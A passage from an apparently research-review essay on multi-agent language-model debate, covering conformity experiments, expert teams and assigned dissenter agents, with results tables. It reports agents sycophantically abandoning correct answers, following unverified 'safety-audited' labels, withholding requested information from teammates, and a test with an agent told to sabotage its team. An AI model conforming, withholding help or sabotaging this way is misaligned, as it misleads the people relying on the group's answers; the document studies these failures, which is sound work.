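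From one round to the next, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 6.9% of its correct mathematics answers in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% when given unrelated text, so peers seem to have made little difference. Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its correct answers in mathematics debates, but its agents agreed with each other less than when they revised alone. The extra text probably confused them rather than making them conform.

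Debate reduced the variety of answers. At least one of the ten Qwen agents was right on 74.3% of the knowledge questions after debate, compared with 87.7% after self-correction. A group can therefore lose correct minority answers even when its agents are more likely to correct a mistake than to make a new one.

In a small test of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, debate scored 90% on 100 knowledge questions, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote before any discussion. In mathematics, debate scored slightly lower than both. The agents rarely changed their answers.

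Like Choi and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues counted votes before and after discussion. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in all ten, which is worse than the martingale result predicts. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% in a group with one agent of each model. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it.

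### How often capable models give in

In a live debate, the pressure on an agent depends on what its peers happen to write. Researchers can control this pressure by writing the peers' answers in advance. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used this method in BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions. The model under test answers after six scripted agents. Its conformity rate is the share of questions it gets right alone but wrong after reading their answers:

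conformity rate = (questions right alone and wrong with peers)/(questions right alone).

When all six peers gave a wrong answer, Qwen2-7B abandoned its correct answer 95.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B. But when the peers were right, following them helped Qwen2-7B correct 98.7% of the mistakes it made alone.

In other tests, the peers first answered several earlier questions. When they got those right and then gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o's conformity rate rose to 37.9%. Weng and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the peers were wrong at first and then right. In that test, Llama-3.1-405B missed 43.2% of the questions it could answer alone. These errors count toward the conformity rate, even though the model disagreed with its peers. Weng and colleagues therefore also calculated an independence rate, the share of questions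 a model answers correctly alone and in both of these tests. It was 19.6% for Qwen2-7B and 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

In classic experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after they had heard several actors give the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this design for 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw seven peers choose the same wrong option. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and counted an answer as conformity only if it matched the peers' answer.

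The models conformed 13.3% of the time on average. Among the six that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone, the rate was 10.4%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced the overall average to 6.7%. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Larger models generally conformed less because they could solve more of the questions.

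The comparison with Asch's participants is loose, because they heard real people speak, whereas the models read a list of letters. The letters also came without arguments, so the test measures the influence of numbers alone. In the party debate, it would cover A's switch but not B's. All 12 models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Even so, the results suggest that an agent that knows a subject well seldom changes its answer just because others disagree.

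### Whose majority it is

Soffer and colleagues then told the models which group they and their peers belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or two groups labeled only Blue and Green. The table shows conformity rates averaged over these three pairings when models answered without explaining their reasoning. In the last two columns, one of the seven peers gave the right answer.

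| Group of the wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the majority's group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

Models followed their own group more often than they followed unlabelled peers, and the other group less often. The drop for the other group was largest when the group labels were meaningless colours, and a Blue model followed a Green majority only 4.2% of the time. Models also followed a wrong AI majority more often (17.4%) than a wrong human one (11.8%).

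In one of Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity to about 5.5%. A correct ally made no clear difference to the models on average when there were no group labels. When labels were added, a correct answer from outside a model's group made the model more likely to follow its own group's mistake. This could matter in a system that combines models from different companies, or where a human reviewer objects to something several AI reviewers have approved.

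Labels that claimed trustworthiness had an even larger effect, although the model had no way to check them. When the wrong majority was labeled safety-aligned or safety-audited and the only correct peer was not, conformity reached 35.8%. Most of the effects of group membership disappeared when models explained their reasoning first, but Soffer and colleagues did not repeat the safety-label test this way. Developers can avoid much of the problem by removing labels from messages unless the labels are relevant to the task and the system has verified them.

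### Agreement in human and AI groups

An AI group may agree more readily than people would in the same position. Shao (2026) tested this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Players must choose the cards that could prove the rule false. The right choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

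Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle and created a deepseek-v4-flash agent for each person. Each agent started with the answer that person had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching AI groups did so 85.2% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

Shao hid the agents' messages from each other to see how much of this agreement came from discussion. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% without the messages, so peers had a large influence. In reasoning mode, full agreement was 91% even without the messages. Copies of the same model mostly reached the same answer independently, which can look like conformity in the final result.

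Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". On the original puzzle, 84% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on the right cards and 12% on the wrong ones. With the new cards, 24.7% agreed on the right ones and 74.0% on the wrong ones. The groups agreed about as often as before, so a developer who measured only agreement would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

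*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The sycophancy label can still be rare in the same collection, because premature consensus describes what the group did and not why. The figures don't prove that agreeing early caused the failures, since hard questions may make both early agreement and failure more likely.

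In the same data, the first majority strongly influenced the final answer. Groups that started with a wrong majority reached the right answer only about a third of the time, while groups that started with a right majority ended up wrong about a tenth of the time. Correct minorities lost more than twice as often as they won the group over. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On questions that required combining several documents, however, letting the agents retrieve information reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

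### Does training make agents conform?

Researchers often blame reinforcement learning from human feedback for conformity among agents. Yao and colleagues call training a likely source of sycophancy, Wynn and colleagues mention it as a possibility, and Bertalanič and Fortuna treat it as the cause. None of them tested this explanation directly.

The obvious test would compare a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with a chat model trained from it. Both would face the same scripted majority on questions they could answer alone. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Comparing Llama with Qwen can't replace this test, because the two families also differ in data, design and much of the rest of their training.

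Wynn and colleagues tested whether a prompt could reduce this tendency. They told agents to maximise their total payoff, with a payoff for each correct answer. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Wynn and colleagues concluded that sycophancy alone doesn't explain why debates fail. The result is only weak evidence about whether training causes the tendency, though, because a habit learned in training could persist when the prompt changes.

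Soffer and colleagues give reasons to doubt that training to please people explains conformity among agents. Human feedback rewards a model for pleasing the person it is answering, not other agents. A model trained to please people should also follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed AI majorities more. Such training also wouldn't explain why a Blue model follows a Green majority less than an unlabelled majority. They think a likelier source is the text models first learn from, which is full of people trusting their own group and doubting outsiders. They cite research by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, who found such biases in base models.

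Some conformity is reasonable. Suppose a question has two options, and an agent is 70% sure of its answer. Seven peers, who are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, all choose the other option. Each peer's choice divides the odds in favour of the agent's answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds fall from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 2.33/1.5⁷ = 0.14, a probability of about 12%, so the agent should switch. But if all seven relied on the same source, their answers count as only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 2.33/1.5 = 1.56, a probability of about 61%, and the agent should keep its answer.

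An agent may therefore abandon a correct answer because it treats answers from copies of one model as independent evidence. This would fit the finding that models conform most on difficult questions, where other opinions should count for more. It would not explain the effect of the colour labels, which are unrelated to whether a peer is likely to be right. A developer could test the idea by telling some agents that their peers all run on the same model and checking whether those agents keep more of their correct answers than the others do.

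## Teams that average an expert's view with everyone else's

In most of the conformity experiments, no agent was known to be more reliable than its peers. But many real teams have an expert, such as the only agent that has read the manual or the one running on the strongest model. If the others follow the expert, the team should do at least as well as the expert would alone. Organisational psychologists call this strong synergy. A team that only matches or beats its average member has weak synergy, which is of little use to a developer who could run the best agent by itself.

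### Four agents, one of them an expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents without assigned roles achieve strong synergy. In each team, four agents answered alone, shared their answers, and then talked for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

In two of the tasks, which come from studies of human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or a yacht fire at sea. The error was the number of places each item was from its position in a ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard, added up over all the items. In a third task, the agents ranked four candidates for student president. The agents ran on two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. One agent was the expert because only it received the official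 reasoning about the items, or all the hidden facts about the candidates.

Some teams heard nothing about the expert. Others received a message that named it, told everyone to start from its complete ranking, and warned against compromising or averaging. Agents could still propose a change if they had a clear reason.

Comparing teams that are told which member is the expert with teams that aren't shows why teams score below their expert. The improvement from being told measures how much a team loses by failing to identify the expert. The remaining gap to the expert's own score measures how much it loses by failing to use an expert it knows about.

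| Average error | Expert not named | Expert named | Expert alone | Lost by not identifying | Lost by not using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Survival at sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

On the survival tasks, almost all of the loss came from not using the expert's view. On the election task, failing to identify the expert caused nearly as much loss as failing to use the expert's view.

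To check whether discussion adds noise to any ranking, Pappu and colleagues gave all four agents the expert's information. These teams had an error of 16.2 on the moon task and did slightly better than a lone expert on the other two tasks, so the problem arose only when three members knew less than the fourth.

An automatic search for a better prompt on the moon task found one that told agents to copy the expert's ranking by default. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone, but a team that only copies its expert has no reason to hold a discussion.

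### What a compromise costs

Suppose an item belongs in 12th place. The expert puts it there, the other three agents put it 4th, and the team settles on 8th. The item is four places too high, and it pushes the items that belong in 8th to 11th place down by one each. If the rest of the ranking is right, the team's error is 4 + 4 = 8, while the expert's is 0. The other three agents would each have an error of 8 + 8 = 16, so the average member's error is 12. The team does better than its average member (weak synergy) but not better than its best member (strong synergy). One or two compromises like this would be enough to explain the ten or so points that teams lost on the survival tasks.

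In one discussion of the moon task, the expert argued for keeping a portable heating unit low on the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits would regulate temperature. Another agent called these points valid, then proposed 8th place as a compromise without explaining why 8th was right.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label what agents did when they disagreed with a named expert. Two people checked the labels in 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of them. The table shows the correlation between how often a team showed each behaviour and how far it fell short of its expert. A positive number means teams with more of the behaviour tended to do worse.

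| Behaviour | Moon survival | Survival at sea | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a middle position | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert keeps its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way to the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

None of the correlations for survival at sea is statistically significant, and neither is the one for experts that kept their position on the moon task. The other correlations may partly reflect how much the agents disagreed at the start, because a team that disagrees more has more to compromise over and starts further from the expert's ranking. The results from the prompt that told agents to copy the expert are better evidence that deference itself reduces the error.

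Earlier psychological studies reported that human teams perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. Pappu and colleagues had no human participants, so their contrast between agents and people relies on those studies. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared matched groups of people and agents on a puzzle like the Wason task. The agents followed majorities more than the people did, made less use of information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner, but these groups had no named expert.

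### Good and bad outliers

If three agents rank an item 4th and one ranks it 12th, an average that gives every view equal weight puts it 6th, a quarter of the way from 4th to 12th. If 12th is correct, the team has made only a quarter of the correction that the expert offered. If 4th is correct, the lone agent is mistaken or malicious, and has done only a quarter of the damage it could have done. The average is the same in both cases, so the team needs other evidence to treat them differently, such as a record of who has been right before.

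In a team of eight, the same lone agent would move the average by only one place. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight agents, each with a single expert. The larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three ranking tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was. This result may not apply to teams that grow by adding experts.

The researchers also tested whether averaging protects a team from a saboteur. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. On both survival tasks, these teams did almost as well as teams without a saboteur. The test had only three runs per condition, and no agent had expert information, so it can't show whether a team could resist a saboteur and learn from an expert at the same time. The worst possible ranking is also easy to distrust, and a saboteur that moved only two important items might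 do more harm.

### What the benchmark losses compare

Pappu and colleagues also ran mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The team for MMLU-Pro, for example, combined GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other four benchmarks cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). A question counts as solved under the "ideal pick" if at least one of the four agents answered it correctly before the discussion.

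| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ideal pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

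Compared with the ideal pick, teams that knew who the expert was lost 3.7% to 24.2%, and teams that didn't know lost 6.3% to 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss for teams that didn't know was (47.5 − 28)/47.5 = 41.1%. In their summary, the researchers give the 6.3% to 41.1% range as the loss even when teams know who the expert is, but it comes from the teams that didn't know.

Teams that didn't know who the expert was trailed the best single model by two percentage points or less on four of the five benchmarks. They were clearly worse only on MATH-500, where they trailed by 10.5 points. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, where they trailed by half a point.

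That success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the expert separately for each question and, whenever any agent had the right answer, named one that did. Some prompts then told the other agents to treat the expert's answer as correct by default. No working team is told which agent has the right answer, though its developer may know that one model is best at chemistry.

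Discussion also scored higher than a simple vote on all five benchmarks, and twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam. Working alone, GPT-5 scored 29% on that exam and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%, so in a vote they could easily outvote it. After discussion, the team scored nearly as well as GPT-5, even though nobody had named it as the expert. This may be because most of these questions have no middle answer. Two agents that rank an item 4th and 12th can compromise on 8th, but agents that favour two different chemical structures have to choose one.

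### Beating the ideal pick

A team can do better than the ideal pick if its discussion produces an answer that no agent had at first. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, built teams that did this in mathematics and physics. One agent studied records of the team's earlier discussions and proposed new procedures for them, which set who speaks in each phase, what role each agent has and what everyone should check. The researchers kept the ten procedures that worked best on 15 training problems. For each new problem, the team ran all ten unchanged, and one agent chose among the resulting solutions.

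On one competition problem, all three agents started with wrong answers. OpenAI's o3-mini had the right method but counted five prime factors instead of six, which halved its result to 1,920. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction, and the team gave the correct answer, 3,840. The agents fixed one step and kept the rest of the argument, which they could not have done by compromising between their final answers.

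On five benchmarks in mathematics and physics, this team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its best member and 59.0% for the ideal pick. When o3-mini played all the roles itself with similar computation, it scored 58.7%. A second team, which worked on knowledge and logic questions, gained much less from having several models. It scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% when Gemini 2.5 Flash played all the roles and 79.6% for the ideal pick. At least one of this team's candidate solutions was right on 87.9% of the questions, but the agent that chose among them often chose a wrong one.

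The researchers argue that teams gain most where agents can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. They asked ten other models to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, and found that teams improved more on benchmarks where these judges did better. The rank correlation across eight benchmarks was 0.90. However, the judges were small or old models, and on six of the eight benchmarks they chose correctly only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The idea is plausible, but these data support it only weakly.

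### Whose view a mixed group adopts

The expert in the ranking tasks had more information than its teammates but ran on the same model or one of similar ability. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which models differ in ability but none has useful information. Groups of 24 agents had to name an object using one of three meaningless five-letter labels. The agents in each group ran on a large, a medium and a small model from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent could see the last 20 labels it had received, and at the start all 20 were the label assigned to its model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sent a label to another agent, until the whole group used the same label.

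In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In two-model contests, GPT-5's label beat the weaker GPT-5-mini's 67% of the time, and Opus 5's beat the weaker Haiku 4.5's 81% of the time. Among three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is too close to show a clear winner.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this influence to how strongly a model favours the most common label in its memory. If a label fills a share m of the memory and the only other label fills the rest, the agent says the first label with probability

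m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1),

where w is the model's assertion strength. Suppose the share is 60%. A model with w = 0 would say the label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model in the test, with w = 2.52, says it 72% of the time, and the largest, with w = 3.44, says it 77% of the time. The larger model's agents therefore hold on to their label longer while the others drift toward it. The researchers estimated w from the same games whose results it explains, so the account still needs a test on new games.

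No label is correct, so the game measures influence rather than accuracy. But it suggests a risk for mixed teams, because a strong model could outweigh a weaker one that has the relevant facts if influence depends on how consistently a model repeats what it has already heard.

### Strong alone, weaker together

An expert's knowledge can also go to waste because agents misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on finding a route through small mazes. Each model first worked alone, once with the full map and once with two half-maps that together showed everything. It then worked with a copy of itself. Each copy saw one half-map, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a partner than alone, even though some had solved almost every maze by themselves. The drop was very small for GPT-5 and especially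 large for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model.

Many failures began with basic communication problems. In one pair, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row, so they disagreed about which positions were open and which were walls. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck asking its partner to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

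A stronger partner did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 as a pair when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing parts of the map, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style and planned only a few steps ahead. Grok-3-mini's performance dropped less with weaker partners, and it challenged their wrong moves instead of deferring.

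Some agents also withhold help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had a common objective and could share information without any disadvantage to themselves. Several models that did badly became nearly optimal when software automatically answered all requests for information. They could evidently do the task but had not been sending each other the requested information. A small reward for each truthful reply helped.

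Davidson and colleagues found a simple remedy for misunderstandings called relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single first message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, although o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less, because by then the weak models had settled into their own way of describing the maze. The ranking teams spoke in random order, so it remains untested whether they would have made better use of an expert that always spoke first.

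## Agents told to disagree

If agents give up correct answers because the rest of the group holds another one, an obvious remedy is an assigned dissenter, an agent told to argue against the group regardless of its own view. Human groups have long used this role, called the devil's advocate. Psychologists have compared it with genuine dissent, which comes from a member who holds the opposing view.

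### Devil's advocates in human groups

In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis studied foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value unity so much that they stop examining alternatives, and he called this groupthink. One of his remedies was to have a devil's advocate at every meeting. His evidence came from historical cases, and later experiments only partly supported the theory. For example, they did not consistently find that close-knit groups make worse decisions.

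Management researchers often tested devil's advocacy alongside dialectical inquiry. Under devil's advocacy, some members attack the group's plan, and under dialectical inquiry they also develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Experiments in the 1980s, including one by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan in 1986, found that groups using either method made better strategic decisions than groups that simply sought consensus.

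*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the quality of each group's recommendations with the average quality of its members' individual recommendations. Groups using either method of structured conflict did significantly better than that average, showing at least weak synergy, but consensus groups did not.

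According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both outperformed unchallenged expert advice. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the evidence as mixed. The comparisons above are between devil's advocacy and no organised dissent, so they leave open whether a sincere dissenter would do better.

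### The same arguments, sincere or assigned

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent in an experiment she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract in Spirituality & Health. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance for three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third person, B, agreed too. In others B argued for a high award, either because B believed in it or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments for a high award were identical either way.

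Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, and explored other possibilities less. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team told some participants what the devil's advocate really believed. Genuine dissent still led to more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the advocate believed the position they had been assigned to argue.

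Since the arguments were the same, the difference must come from how people treated them. One reason may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence that a plan is flawed. Suppose a plan is 70% likely to be sound, and a colleague objects to 20% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones. When she objects, the odds that the plan is sound fall from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.58, a probability of about 37%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the probability stays at 70% unless the content of the argument changes it.

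Nemeth gives another reason in Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent may change their mind or explain what still troubles them, but someone who is pretending keeps defending the assigned position.

In a real meeting, the advocate's arguments may also be weaker. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that an assigned advocate has little to gain by pressing hard and often doesn't.

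Dissent can also affect what information a group looks for. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members already favoured the same option, and others were split into a majority and a minority. Half of the conditions included a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The members' confidence helped to explain the effect, which makes sense because people who feel sure of their choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

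### Debaters with orders to oppose

AI developers began with assigned dissent. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Liang and colleagues wanted to improve on self-reflection, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. They found that once a model was confident in an answer, reflection seldom led it to a new idea, even if the answer was wrong. In their system, one debater answers the question, and a second is told to disagree and give its own answer and reasons. After each round, a judge either picks an answer or asks for another round, up to a limit of three.

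In one problem, the debaters had to find Alice's average speed if she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down again at 3. The first debater averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The second objected, mistakenly, that the problem didn't give the distance. The distance cancels out, but the objection led the debaters to think about distance and time. If the path is d metres long, Alice walks 2d metres in d + d/3 seconds, so her average speed is 1.5 metres per second. The second debater worked this out in its next turn, and the judge accepted the answer.

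On 200 problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 29.5% with a majority vote. Debate raised its score to 37.0%, still well below the 51.0% that GPT-4 scored alone. A debate produced about two and a half times as much text as a single step-by-step answer.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the debaters had to oppose each other, using Chinese sentences with ambiguous words. One literally translates as "eat up an enemy division" but means to destroy it. The mildest instruction required the debaters to agree on every point. The standard instruction said only that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. Another asked for disagreement on most points, and the strictest required it on every point.

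Some opposition between debaters was necessary for good translations, but the strictest instruction to disagree, which produced a disagreement rate of 98.8%, did not lead to the best translations. Liang and colleagues suspect that debaters who are never allowed to agree start trying to win instead of looking for the truth.

The judge also tended to side with the objector. When GPT-3.5-turbo played all three roles in 200 translation debates, the objector, who spoke second, won 104 times and the first debater won 87 times. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the objector won 124 to 67. This preference helps when first answers are usually wrong, as they often were on material chosen to mislead, but on easier questions it would replace right answers with wrong ones.

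### When 90% agreement works better

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested this kind of debate on more ordinary questions. Using GPT-3.5-turbo, they compared it with other methods on seven datasets. The largest medical dataset, MedQA, has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The best version of the debate scored 58% on MedQA, while a single agent scored 60%. The best method, which combined several answers without debate, scored 65%. Across the datasets, the debate's final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater, which had to contradict even correct answers.

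They then added "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the second debater's prompt. On 376 medical exam questions, a high value of X improved accuracy by about 15%. A similar instruction improved Du and colleagues' peer debate by about 5% and barely affected a third debate system. With X set to 90, the debate with an assigned opponent went from the worst method on MedQA to the best.

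That ranking somewhat overstates how good the method is. The 376 questions were part of MedQA, so Smit and colleagues chose the setting partly on the questions they then used to test it. The same setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

On 50 of Liang and colleagues' counter-intuitive problems, the pattern reversed, and less agreement gave better results. A simple calculation shows how the same dissenter can help on one task and hurt on another. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, and q the chance that the dissenter finds the right answer when the first is wrong. If either answer is right, the judge picks it with probability j. If the dissenter always objects, then

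accuracy = j × (p + (1 − p) × q).

If j = 0.8 and q = 0.3, accuracy on hard problems where the first answer is right 26% of the time rises to 0.8 × (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.3) = 39%. On questions where the first answer is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls slightly, to 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 58%, because the dissenter has fewer mistakes to correct and the judge has more right answers to reject.

The format of the questions probably contributed to the reversal. Smit and colleagues turned each arithmetic problem into a choice between two answers, so a debater that contradicted a wrong answer had to give the right one. On a medical question with four options, a debater that contradicted a wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers. The arithmetic result is also weak evidence, because there were only 50 problems and a single agent scored 50% on them, the score expected from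 guessing.

On the medical questions, the best setting allowed the second debater to agree 90% of the time, so it was barely an assigned dissenter.

### A dissenter for silent groups

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, criticise earlier multi-agent systems for favouring cooperation over critique, on the assumption that aligned agents make better decisions. They describe a problem called silent agreement, in which agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing, criticising or checking it. In two existing medical systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, this happened on 61% to 89% of hard questions from two benchmarks.

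It is less clear that silence caused the errors. If silence had nothing to do with accuracy, it would be as common among wrong answers as among all answers. For MedAgents on MedQA, 64.0% of all answers came from silent agreement, as did 61.9% of the wrong ones. For MDAgents, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%. Wang and colleagues report statistical tests that link silence to errors in both systems, but in these figures silence was more common among wrong answers only for MDAgents.

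The Catfish Agent is meant to keep a group of AI agents from agreeing uncritically on a diagnosis. It is named after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. A moderator agent first rates the difficulty of the case. In easy cases, the moderator proposes a diagnosis and the Catfish Agent comments on it. In harder cases, the Catfish Agent joins a team of specialists with a specialty of its own. It looks for contradictions, overlooked diagnoses and poorly supported conclusions, and objects when it finds them, more forcefully if the others are agreeing quickly and uncritically. In the hardest cases, several teams work in turn, and the Catfish Agent chooses its own role and decides when to step in.

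In one such case, a team was choosing a treatment for a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure, and wanted to replace one of her drugs. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that this would not directly address her blood pressure. It also warned about her potassium level and suggested adding the drug amlodipine instead, and the team switched to that option. The objection gave the other agents specific medical claims to check, which a bare statement of disagreement would not have done.

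Wang and colleagues tested parts of the design on hard MedQA questions, using GPT-4o for every agent. The table shows overall accuracy and how often silent agreement occurred in cases of intermediate difficulty.

| Where the Catfish Agent took part | Accuracy | Silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 61.8% |
| Moderator's decision only | 39% | 51.5% |
| Team discussion only | 44% | 33.3% |
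| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Both, adjusting its tone | 50% | 17.1% |

On nine sets of hard medical questions, a team of o3-mini agents with a Catfish Agent averaged 45.2%, while o3-mini alone averaged 28.0%. The team also outperformed MedAgents and MDAgents in 17 of 18 comparisons that used the same GPT models, and tied with MedAgents in the remaining one.

These gains may not carry over to ordinary cases. The benchmark's designers picked the hard questions partly because models did badly on them, and GPT-4o alone answered only 32% of the MedQA ones correctly. Dissent can help most when first answers are usually wrong. The test also didn't include a version where the extra agent asked the others to explain their answers but never objected, so some of the improvement may come from more discussion rather than dissent.

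### Discouraging conformity in every agent

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes all the agents harder to sway by warning each one that some of its peers may be adversarial. Each agent has to look for flaws in the others' reasoning and change its own answer only if it finds a clear sign that the answer is wrong. The agents don't have to disagree, and the group doesn't need to reach a consensus.

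Software chooses the final answer by scoring the whole debate instead of counting the last votes. An answer gets 20 points for each agent that starts with it. After each round of discussion, it gets 30 points for each agent that adopts it and 20 for each that keeps it, and loses 25 for each that abandons it. The software divides the points gained or lost after the first round of discussion by 2, those after the second by 3, and so on. Cui and colleagues argue that agents with this prompt change their answers only for good reasons, so a change suggests that the new answer is better.

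The study compared four combinations of prompts and decision rules on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. Most groups had four agents running on Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows average accuracy after one round of discussion.

| Prompt | Majority vote | Scoring the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

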